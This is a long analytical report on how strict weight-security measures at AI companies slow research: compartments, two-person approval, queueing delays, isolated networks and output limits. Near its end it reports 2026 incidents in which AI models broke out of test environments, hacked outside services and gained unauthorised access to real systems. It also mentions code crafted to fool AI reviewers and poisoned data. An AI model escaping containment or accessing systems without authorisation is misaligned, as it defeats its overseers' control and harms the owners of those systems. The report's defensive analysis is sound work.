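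Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret training method works with different kinds of data. With no compartments, she sends a colleague a chat message and gets the whole method back. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary. At level 3, the owner of the other team's compartment has to authorise the exchange, and a member of that team writes a summary that leaves out the method itself. Level 4 requires two approvals, and any document in which she uses the summary inherits its restrictions. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the other team, and her request goes through administrators who may not see its technical content. A security officer reviews the answer, then two people together hand it to her on a storage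 device.

The example gives no waiting times, but if Dr. Chen needs three rounds of questions and each takes two days, she waits six days for what she could have learned in one conversation. Someone on the other team also has to stop work to write the summary, which answers only the question she thought to ask. She never sees the rest of the method, where she might have noticed a mistake or found an idea for her own work. Brundage likewise says that compartmentalisation puts fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem.

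Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because insights exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. They expect levels 1 and 2 to be a small burden. The constraints at level 3 are noticeable but within the range that defence contractors already accept, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a whole company works. Level 5 forbids anyone in the most sensitive compartments from belonging to a second compartment, which is especially hard on AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

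Compartments would also limit AI assistants. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal restricted work to an employee who isn't cleared for it. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, an engineer accused of planting a recording device at OpenAI had used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. To prevent such searches, a company would have to confine each assistant to its user's compartment, so it would have less information to draw on. Level 4 also bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. These limits would affect the daily work of researchers who now leave much of their coding to AI agents.

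The experts behind these levels mostly agreed that strict compartmentalisation is costly. They disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost, which depends on how valuable a company's insights are. Their estimates of the cost deserve some caution, because only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, and most of the others worked in security. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much because they are so easy to memorize and pass on. He would concentrate on the weights instead. Thiergart's warning about prohibitive costs was also about extreme compartmentalisation, so it is weak evidence of what a company would lose by restricting only its weights.

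## Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions

Even if only a few people have access to the weights, each of them can misuse the weights alone. Multi-party approval requires at least one other person to consent to a sensitive action, so a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague, or take over a second account. Honest researchers also have to wait for approval, and the wait can grow much faster than the number of requests.

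### Which actions need approval

A second person's approval is most needed for reading or moving the weights, running new code on the machines that hold them, and changing security settings. New code could copy the weights while appearing to run an experiment, and a changed setting could turn off the alarm that would have detected the copying.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) describes Anthropic's version of two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights identifies herself with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Her permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic also tightened the rules for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, a named team is responsible for each critical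 part, and whoever makes a change must sign it cryptographically, which makes it harder to pass off a change as a colleague's.

The SL5 Task Force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It lets each company list the actions that need two people, but emphasises those that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone with the highest of the draft's five levels of personnel clearance. New code may run in the weight enclave (the innermost part of the isolated network, where systems handle the weights directly) only after it has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and the AI chips themselves must refuse unsigned code.

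In the earlier illustration, an access list of 100 people carried a risk of about 10% a year that at least one of them would steal the weights or lose control of their account. Requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk to about 0.5%, the chance that this happens with at least two people in the same year. This assumes that the cases are independent and that an honest approver always recognises a malicious request. If approvers let half of the malicious requests through, the risk rises to about 5%.

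Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, so Anthropic doesn't claim that its approvals stop everyone on the access list.

### Why waits grow faster than the workload

Suppose a reviewer can handle m requests an hour and receives r an hour on average. Under the same assumptions as for the shared research system,

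average time to clear a request = 1 / (m − r)

This time includes the review itself as well as the wait for it.

If a reviewer can handle one request an hour and is busy 80% of the time, a request takes 5 hours on average to clear, including the wait. At 95% load, the average is 20 hours, or two and a half working days. A 19% rise in requests therefore quadruples the time to clear one, and at 100% load the backlog grows without limit. Delays grow this quickly because requests come in bunches, and a reviewer with little spare time is still working through one bunch when the next arrives.

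Delays are much shorter when each decision is quick. If the reviewer only has to read a short justification and can handle 12 requests an hour, a request takes an average of 25 minutes instead of 5 hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. Approving access to a model may be this quick, but approving new code takes far longer.

A company can also hire more reviewers. If a second reviewer shares the queue that took 20 hours, the average time falls to 1.3 hours, but the company pays another salary and each reviewer has no requests to review for about half of the day. Adding reviewers is harder when the approver must be a custodian, because the company wants to keep that group small. If the company instead uses the second reviewer to add another approval after the first, the average time rises to 40 hours.

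The formula doesn't account for times when reviewers are unavailable. They have meetings, holidays and other work, and a request made on a Friday evening may wait until Monday.

### Evidence from software teams

Anthropic says its stricter code reviews don't significantly reduce engineering speed, but it gives no waiting times, and the claim doesn't cover requests for access to the weights. The best measurements of approval rules come from ordinary software development, where teams have long required a second person to check a change before it takes effect.

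DORA, a research programme at Google, reports in its guidance *Streamlining change approval* that software delivery gets worse when changes need approval from outside the team, typically from a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes). DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim reached the same conclusion in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which analyses the State of DevOps surveys from 2014 to 2017. They found, as quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, that teams with outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, and that their share of failed changes was no lower.

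These survey correlations can't establish that the boards caused the delays. Octopus Deploy says that some companies set up a board after a series of failures. Such companies might have had even more failed changes without one, in which case the surveys would understate the benefit.

Boards may also achieve little because they rarely refuse anything. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a study in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. The boards may have been careless, but engineers may also submit only the changes they expect to pass.

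The most detailed recent figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

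| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Time within which 90% of the pull requests with a written human review were finished | 63 hours | 73 hours |

The time in the last row runs from the first saved piece of code to the end of the review. It peaked near 114 hours before falling. If reviewers had been busy more than half the time at the start, doubling their load would have created a backlog that never cleared. The company avoided this by sending fewer changes through careful human review. Humans approved many changes without comment, and others got only an AI review or an automatic approval. A strict security rule would have ruled these out, and the company would have had to accept longer waits or find more reviewers.

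The changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each change, citing a 2018 study of code review at Google for the claim that larger changes attract more review attention. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they can't rule out slower damage. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use.

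### How security review differs from quality review

Every reviewer has to read and understand someone else's work, and requests pile up when she is busy, whatever she is looking for. These studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how delays arise, but a poorer guide to how long a security review takes. In a quality review, the author usually wants the reviewer to find any mistakes, whereas a security reviewer has to allow for an author who has hidden something on purpose or a thief using the author's account. Looking for hidden tricks probably takes longer, which lowers m.

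The survey results on failed changes are weak evidence about theft. Tests and complaints usually reveal a faulty change, and engineers can reverse it. A company may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and it can't get them back. A high approval rate is also weaker evidence of careless review in security, because nearly all requests are honest and a good reviewer should approve them. Even if the approver is careless, a thief with one stolen account has to involve a second person, who might notice something odd.

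Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend a fast review in which a teammate checks the change and software tests it. This can satisfy a basic two-person rule, but a teammate is more likely to trust whoever wrote the change and approve it without looking closely. The SL5 draft's custodian will often come from outside the team, so this approval is closer to the kind that DORA associates with slow delivery.

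### When AI agents propose most of the work

AI agents raise the number of requests without giving human reviewers more time. If a reviewer can handle one request an hour and is busy half the time, a request takes 2 hours on average, including the wait. If agents raise the number of requests by 60%, the average rises to 5 hours, and if they raise it by 90%, it rises to 20 hours. If they double it, the reviewer never catches up. The load per reviewer did double in the company that He and colleagues studied.

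Human approval can become the slowest step in research done by AI agents. An agent that writes an experiment in half an hour and waits 5 hours for permission to run it spends over 90% of that time waiting. AI-generated code may also need more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each round takes an hour of review, that difference alone would raise reviewers' load from 80% to 89% of capacity, and the average time per round, including the wait, from 5 hours to 9.5. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so this effect may depend on the company or the tools.

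Reviewers under this pressure tend to look at less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 AI research and development organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", which suggests people who run many agents at once. Only about half of this group's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before coding agents became visible in the data, so agents explain only part of the low rate.

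*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A security team would want these contributors' changes to get more scrutiny than core members' changes, because it knows least about these contributors.

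Agents also make it unclear who counts as the second person. If a researcher tells an agent to write some code and then approves it, the company's records may list the agent as author and the researcher as reviewer, even though one person, or one stolen account, controlled both steps. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that people involved in reviewing AI-written changes are often steering the agent rather than checking its work independently. To keep the protection, a company has to treat the researcher as the author and find another human reviewer. A second agent is a poor substitute if it runs on the same model, because the same malicious instruction might fool both.

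Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the human code review by keeping agents' experiments away from the weights. Agents may run code that hasn't passed full human review, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclave. Only code that will run inside the enclave needs full review. This helps with experiments on small models, but less with interpretability research, which needs the weights themselves.

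The draft also forbids interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher can't run a line of code, look at the result and then decide what to type next. Someone who would normally try 20 variations in an afternoon could submit them all as one program for a single review. But if each variation depends on the result of the last, she needs 20 reviews, which at 5 hours each would take 100 working hours, or more than 12 working days.

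### Faster approval and what it gives up

A company can approve a whole class of actions in advance, such as researchers putting any set of questions to a model as long as only text comes out. Anthropic's time-limited permissions are similar, because a researcher who needs the weights 30 times in an afternoon may be able to make one request instead of 30. With either approach, a second person no longer checks each action. Under a time-limited permission, anyone who takes over the researcher's account can act alone until the permission expires.

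Classes of actions can also be broader than they look. In RAND's example, an engineer extracts the weights by choosing her own loss functions, which would fit a class called "training experiments". Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could get data out by combining operations that are each harmless and authorised. They suggest that the hardware could check the whole sequence of operations, but they list whether this is feasible for ordinary AI workloads as an open question.

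Software can check routine requests in seconds. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review when someone makes a minor update to a change that a person has already approved. This saves reviewers from reading the same code twice, but a minor update is also a good place to hide malicious code. An attacker who obtains the same checking software can try different versions of a malicious change until one passes. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about code written specifically to mislead an AI reviewer, and they consider current defences against it too weak to stop sophisticated attackers.

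If software clears the routine requests, people can concentrate on the rare ones. Suppose it clears 90% of the requests in the queue that took 20 hours. Even if the remaining ones take 3 hours each to review, the average time to clear one falls to about 4 hours. Reviewers can also be more attentive when they aren't approving the same thing all day. The sorting is the weak point, because an attacker will try to make a dangerous request look routine.

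Random checks work better against attacks that need many requests. If people check 5% of the requests that software has cleared, and always recognise a malicious one, they have a 64% chance of catching a thief who needs 20 requests to take the weights out bit by bit, but only a 5% chance of catching someone who needs a single request to turn off the limit on outgoing data. A person should therefore approve every change to the security settings in advance, which takes researchers little time as long as such changes are rare.

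If a training run fails at three in the morning, the engineer on duty may need access to the weights at once. The company can pay a second approver to be on call, or let the engineer act alone and review her actions afterwards. A later review is enough for a change that engineers can reverse, but it can't undo a theft. Exceptions also tend to accumulate. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls, and the ways around them, among its next steps.

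## Isolated networks and limits on what may leave them

Approval rules fail when an approver is careless or an attacker fools the checking software. An isolated network with a physical limit on outgoing data still protects the weights in those cases, because a thief has no fast way to get terabytes out. But the isolation also cuts researchers off from the internet, which most of them use all day.

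Thiergart and colleagues designed such a network in version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard (March 2026). The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many numbers undecided, including the size of the output limit. It builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) put the draft on the programme of a July workshop, alongside a RAND standard for SL3.

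### One boundary inside another

The outer boundary runs around the whole isolated network. Companies develop, train and internally use their protected models there, and nothing on the network connects to the outside world. The network can cover several buildings. For example, a company could connect a secured floor in San Francisco to a data centre in another state by an encrypted line. The line needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Researchers therefore don't have to move to the data centre, but they depend on the line. If the devices block all traffic when they fail, and each is out of order 1% of the time, the office loses its connection for about 40 of 2,000 working hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices among their open questions.

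The inner boundary surrounds each weight enclave. An enclave must fit in a single facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave.

| Place | What runs there | Which code may run | How data gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network outside the enclaves | Small and lower-risk models, prototypes, experiments by AI agents | Unreviewed code in confined environments, otherwise approved software | No outside connection |
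| Weight enclave | Training, running, fine-tuning and studying the protected models | Only tested and signed code | Through a link with a physical speed limit, or on encrypted drives that people carry |

The speed limit applies only to data leaving an enclave, so a researcher can send a large dataset in quickly but can't get one out quickly.

The limit doesn't protect ideas, because they are so small. A training trick that fits into a kilobyte would cross a link of 100 kilobytes per second in a hundredth of a second. Only the outer boundary helps against such leaks. It also makes it harder for an intruder to reach an enclave, but it affects almost everything researchers do. A company that cares much more about its weights than its ideas might therefore be better off with the enclaves than with isolating everything around them.

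### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has read about a new probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity (its activations) to detect false answers. She wants to try it on her company's newest model. She needs an open-source library, a public set of 100,000 questions and the model's activations. Any waiting times in this example are illustrative.

She starts by leaving her phone outside. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in rooms with access to the isolated network, so she can't call a colleague in another city from her desk. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort. The draft doesn't specify how many people one escort may accompany. If the limit is ten, a company with 200 escorted researchers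 in these rooms needs 20 escorts at a time. That is mainly a financial cost, provided enough people can get the clearance. Working outside office hours is a bigger problem. She can't check on an experiment from home, so if it crashes at eight in the evening, it may go unnoticed until nine the next morning. Staff on a night shift could restart it, but they may not know why it failed.

The library and the questions first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there checks them for malicious code and for content written to manipulate AI models, such as poisoned training examples. If it wrongly flags 1% of the questions, reviewers have 1,000 to look at, which takes nearly 17 hours at one minute each. The researcher can avoid the wait by dropping the flagged questions and using the other 99,000. She can't drop flagged files from the library, because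 a program usually doesn't run with a file missing.

Another reason libraries cause more delay than datasets is that they depend on one another. If a researcher's library needs three further packages, and she discovers each missing one only when the program fails, an import that should take one day takes four. A company can prevent most of this delay by importing popular packages in advance and updating them every night. RAND's SL5 benchmark limits this solution because it accepts only software that the company developed itself or got from an extremely reliable source. The screening also doesn't guarantee safety. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection of manipulative content is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

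The researcher next writes her code and tries it on a small model outside the enclave. Since she may run unreviewed code in a confined environment, this goes almost as fast as before until something breaks. Looking up an error message used to take her a minute, but now it takes 15 because she has to go to a connected computer in another room. Ten such errors add 2.3 hours to her work. An offline copy of the documentation could save some of this time, though it won't cover a fault discovered last week. If a chip or its driver fails, the supplier's engineers can't inspect the machine remotely.

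She also loses any coding assistant that runs on another company's servers. Her company's own newest model can run inside an enclave and send text to the isolated network, so researchers at a leading company could keep a strong assistant. It can't search the web, though. Researchers at a company whose models are half a year behind would lose more, because they have probably been using a competitor's model. The programs that turn a model into a coding agent also have to go through the staging area, so the versions on the isolated network will be somewhat out of date.

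The code then has to pass testing and signing before it can run in the enclave. A program that worked on a small model may run out of memory on a large one. The researcher can't log in to investigate, so she has only the records she told the program to keep. If each version has a 50% chance of working, she needs two submissions on average, which take 10 hours at 5 hours each. The company could reduce this time by letting her test the code outside the enclave on a model of the same size filled with random numbers. That model would be useless to a thief and would reveal most memory problems, but it would occupy as many chips as the real one.

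Getting the result out is the easiest step. If each layer of the model has a width of 16,384, meaning it computes 16,384 numbers for each token, a simple probe on one layer also has about 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes each, that is 33 kilobytes, which takes a third of a second to transfer at 100 kilobytes per second. Publishing the result takes longer because it also has to leave the isolated network, but she needs to do this only once per project.

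After the import, these rules add 12.3 hours, or about one and a half working days, to each iteration on the large model. An iteration that used to take three days now takes four and a half, so she completes 34% fewer of them if she has nothing else to do during the reviews. An iteration on the small model now takes 3.3 days, so she completes 9% fewer. Most of the delay in this example comes from the rules about code in the enclave. She can work on another experiment while she waits for a review, but not while she walks to another computer to get online.

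### How low an output limit can go

The time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the speed of the link. For a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes:

| Output limit | Time to copy all 2 TB | Time to copy a tenth | Text it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 250,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 23 days | 25,000 tokens per second |
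| 3.2 kB per second | 20 years | 2 years | 800 tokens per second |

The last row matches RAND's example for SL4, a yearly cap of 5% of the size of the weights. The third column uses RAND's rule of thumb for effective size. By that rule, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second gives the company only about three weeks to notice a theft.

A thief who uses the whole link also blocks everyone else's work, which somebody would notice within minutes. If he keeps to a tenth of the traffic to avoid notice, he needs 231 days even for the smaller amount. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online essay, similarly suggests that a company might be able to cap the total output of the servers that answer customers' queries so tightly that even an attacker who fully controlled them couldn't get the weights out. If the cap can't be that tight, the attacker still has to take over a substantial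 part of the outgoing traffic.

Whether such a cap is practical depends on how much text the model must produce. A popular service that produces a million tokens per second sends out about 4 megabytes per second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in less than six days. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving public services out of the isolated network. They designed it mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

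A thousand researchers who each read ten tokens per second would need only 10,000 tokens per second, well within a limit of 100 kilobytes per second. But if AI agents each write 50 tokens per second, the same limit allows only 500 of them to work at once, and RAND's stricter example allows only 16. A company that has automated much of its research may want to run many thousands.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. A company can remove the model's reasoning text and send out only its final answers. If reasoning makes up 90% of what the agents write, the limit then allows 5,000 agents instead of 500. But then only a program inside the enclave can read the reasoning, for example to check whether an agent is misbehaving. The company can also let the protected model write only the plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.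 This saves even more bandwidth, but the research may suffer if the weaker models make mistakes that the stronger one would have avoided. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and the draft calls for other controls if they aren't.

RAND reports a "heated debate" about output limits among the experts it interviewed. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly restrict legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND doesn't report how many experts took each side or what limits they had in mind. They may have disagreed about harm partly because some work needs much more data than other work. People who exchange text with a model would barely notice a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, but anyone who needs large amounts of data from inside the model couldn't work under it. The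 disagreement about effectiveness may depend partly on how much of a model a thief needs. If the thief needs all of the weights rather than a tenth, the same limit gives the company ten times as long to respond.

Anthropic has some practical experience with a looser version, which *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Unusually heavy traffic can reveal a theft, which Anthropic's security systems can then block. The company expects to lower the limits over time, until thieves would find it very difficult to copy the weights without being detected first, even if they had broken into many of its other systems. Introducing the controls also forced Anthropic to find out which data leaves its internal systems and why, which has helped it detect and respond to attacks.

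Anthropic has kept developing and selling models under these controls, so an AI company can operate with a first version of them. The company doesn't disclose the limits or whether they have slowed anyone down. Its experience is therefore little help in predicting how much a cap as strict as RAND's would slow research.

### Research that has to stay inside

The hardest case for an output limit is a study that needs a model's activations. In a model with 100 layers of width 16,384, each token produces

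100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes

of activations. A million tokens, about as much text as seven or eight novels, produce 3.3 terabytes, which is more than the 2 terabytes of weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, the activations for a single token take 33 seconds to leave the enclave, and those for a million tokens take more than a year.

The company can't solve this by raising the limit. A limit high enough to let out the activations for a million tokens in one day would also let a thief copy all the weights in less than 15 hours. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place interpretability research inside the enclaves, where large amounts of data can move between machines without crossing the boundary.

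Some studies need much less data. The activations of one layer come to 33 kilobytes per token. A researcher who wants them only for the last token of each of 10,000 questions has to export 328 megabytes, which takes 55 minutes if nobody else is using the link. She can then analyse them outside the enclave with any code she likes. This works if she already knows which layer and which token matter, but finding that out is often the purpose of the study.

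If she doesn't know, she has to explore the data inside the enclave, where the draft forbids interactive coding. Her company could give her a signed viewing program with many settings, so she can pick a layer, a set of questions and a chart type without submitting new code each time. A 200-kilobyte chart reaches her screen in two seconds. With a good viewer, she might do most of her exploring at nearly her old speed, but she would still need a review for any analysis its designers hadn't anticipated. Each setting also gives an attacker something to exploit, though the output limit contains this risk because even a badly designed viewer can't send out data faster than the link allows.

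In the guarded room of RAND's SL3 benchmark, where engineers may run any code on the weights, she could look at as much output as she wants, because she can take out of the room only what she remembers or writes down. Apart from having no internet access, she could work almost as she does now. But RAND warns that it may become harder to keep storage devices out of such a room. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the weights from sabotage, which searching people at the door doesn't prevent if they can run any code they like. A company mainly worried about theft could reasonably prefer the room for this work, but it would then not meet the SL5 draft's requirements.

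### Training at more than one site

Companies may want to spread a training run over several sites when no single site has enough chips or electricity. In ordinary training, the sites have to exchange updates to the weights after every step, and an update can be as large as the weights. If an update is 2 terabytes and a step takes 30 seconds, each site has to send 67 gigabytes per second. This is 670,000 times what a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow.

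Researchers have developed training methods that need far less communication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes the best-known one, DiLoCo. Each site trains by itself for, say, 100 steps before the sites exchange their updates. With 30-second steps, they would exchange 2 terabytes every 50 minutes, so each site would need 670 megabytes per second, still about 6,700 times the limit. Even if the sites compressed their updates to a tenth of the size, sending one would take 23 days at the limit.

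The other option is to carry the updates on encrypted drives. If couriers exchange them once a day, each site trains for 2,880 steps between exchanges, almost 30 times as many as in MIRI's example. The longer the sites train separately, the more their models diverge, and the less each may gain from the other's updates. If the journey takes eight hours and the sites stop training until the drives arrive, their chips are idle for a third of the day. If the sites keep training, the updates are eight hours old when they arrive.

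Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange between sites a day. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the company adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. The attempts are text, so they need much less bandwidth than weight updates. A connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second can carry about 2.2 billion tokens a day. One site could generate attempts with its own copy of the model, send them to another site for training, and receive the new weights by courier the next day. Its attempts would always come from a slightly outdated model, which could make the training less effective.

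Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether training across several sites would remain feasible under these rules. They also leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can, a later version of the standard might allow fast links between enclaves; otherwise, a company may have to do each large training run at a single site.

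The delay could be much longer than any wait for approval. Suppose a company has its chips split equally among three sites and needs three months for a training run that uses all of them. The same run would take nine months at one site. Meanwhile, the other two sites could run experiments, which used most of the R&D compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied. But the new model would still arrive six months late unless the company settled for a smaller one. The company could avoid this choice by building a single site large enough for its biggest runs, but it would have to decide to do so years in advance.

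## What AI developers and security experts say about the size of the slowdown

The waiting times in the earlier worked examples are made up. Better figures would have to come from people who have run security at AI companies, worked under it or studied it. They broadly agree that strict security slows research, but few of them say by how much, and several of the numbers people cite measure something other than the slowdown.

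### RAND's interviews

The broadest collection of expert opinion is still RAND's set of 32 interviews. Fourteen interviewees were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half had experience inside frontier AI companies, but 22 of the 32 worked in security, and they probably know more about how controls work than about what it is like to wait for one in the middle of a project.

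RAND's main finding on speed is that compromises on productivity rise markedly at SL4. This is because a company at this level has to reduce the parts of its systems that an attacker could exploit until people can check everything that remains, often by hand. Every library, shortcut or network connection that makes researchers' work easier must also be checked, so the company removes many of them. At SL4, preventing leaks also takes priority over the company's other goals, so the security team no longer has to give way when a rule delays an important experiment.

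This compares security levels but doesn't quantify the slowdown. It would be true whether research losses rose from 1% at SL3 to 5% at SL4 or from 10% to 50%.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed about the basics at SL4 and SL5. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that seemed likely to seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of how beneficial, necessary or costly they would be varied widely. RAND doesn't give those estimates. It published rounded averages of experts' scores for how feasible each type of attack is, but it describes their views on productivity only in words. It also doesn't say whether the company staff expected larger losses than the government specialists did.

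Some of this disagreement was probably about the benefits of SL5 rather than how much it slows research. RAND heard one opinion that the SL3 measures are enough to stop every attacker, and another that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Someone with either opinion would see little benefit in SL5, so they could say it slows research too much even if the slowdown were only 2%. The range of opinions is therefore a poor guide to the range of possible slowdowns.

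The experts also didn't agree on which measures provide most of the protection, so it is hard for a company to know whether it could drop the most disruptive ones and keep most of the security. RAND published its report in 2024, before researchers handed much of their coding to AI agents, so even a precise estimate from these interviews would need updating.

### A forecast from inside Anthropic

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Checklist* that ASL-4 security is roughly the most Anthropic could put in place "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts". ASL-4 is the level above ASL-3 on Anthropic's own scale. He describes it as requiring protection against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, which is close to RAND's SL4.

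Bowman puts ASL-4 just inside the limit of what Anthropic could work under, and he expected heavy interference to start somewhere above it. RAND sees a marked rise in the compromises a company must make at SL4 itself. The two views are compatible, since a company can make many more compromises and still get its research done.

Elsewhere in the essay, Bowman writes that deploying models under ASL-4 or ASL-5 precautions could be unprecedentedly costly and need long lead times. Those precautions also include safeguards against misuse, and he doesn't say how much of the cost would come from protecting the weights.

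He has an advantage over most of RAND's interviewees because his own group would have to do its research under these rules. But he runs a research group, not a security team, and he presents the essay as his current best guess. It does not commit Anthropic to anything, and he expects most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few of its major points. He also wrote it before Anthropic had activated even ASL-3.

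He expected ASL-3 to stay close to familiar industry practice, which is consistent with Anthropic's later claim that stricter code reviews didn't significantly reduce engineering speed. But that claim covers a single measure at a level below ASL-4, so it makes the ASL-4 forecast only slightly more credible.

One reader who replied to the essay agreed that SL5 would be a large burden to work under, particularly for a company that adopted it in a hurry. The reader still thought such security would be crucial once AI systems make AI research several times faster, and expected commercial products to matter less by then. A company that switches to new rules before its tools work under them has to stop the affected research, while one that prepared in advance can move each project when the replacement is ready. The losses from a rushed switch end when the move is complete, but the daily friction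 continues for as long as the rules apply.

### Numbers that measure something else

Brundage writes that a company couldn't accept a security measure that slowed its research or product development by "say, 50%", or annoyed its researchers so much that they all left for a competitor. The 50% figure is a hypothetical, not an estimate. He adds that most measures have a smaller effect, though adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

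Under the simple model used earlier, with equal weights on labour and compute, waiting would have to cut effective labour by 75% to halve a company's research output. The researcher on the isolated network completed 34% fewer iterations. If every researcher at the company slowed by the same amount, output would fall by about 19%. A 50% loss is easier to reach if each experiment depends on the one before, because adding three days to every three-day iteration would then be enough.

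Strict security can also set research back by excluding researchers, a loss that calculations based on approval times don't include. Brundage thinks the loss from some extreme measures is "potentially infinite" because they could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. His example is a rule requiring everyone at a frontier company to hold a US security clearance, which would exclude many non-citizens whose work is critical.

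*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, also gives "slowdown" percentages, but these describe the effects of sabotage. By December 2027 in the scenario, US cyberattacks slow the leading Chinese developer by 40%, and Chinese attacks slow the leading US company by 5%. Dean drew partly on a January 2025 poll of ten people at an AI security forecasting session, who estimated how much better US systems would need to be at hacking than Chinese ones for the US to gain an extra month's lead within three months.

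The fictional US company moves from SL3 to SL5 in about a year, but Dean doesn't estimate how much research it loses to its own security rules. If anything, his sabotage figures suggest a smaller net slowdown. He imagines hidden bugs that disrupt a rival's work for weeks or months, and a company that keeps intruders out avoids those delays as well as the theft. His scenario doesn't show how the time saved would compare with the time lost to the rules.

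Dean also reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI company will successfully adopt SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

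The answers to the first statement fit the view that SL5 is burdensome for companies, but respondents may have been thinking of money or technical difficulty rather than lost research. On the second statement, which is about lead time, most respondents were more pessimistic than the SL5 Task Force, though the Task Force's target of three to six months assumes early preparation. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also not representative of those who would have to work under SL5.

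### Delays that companies reported in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two companies described actual delays. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations.

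Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The companies reported the details themselves, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its follow-up, *Path to Astra* (2026), and in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

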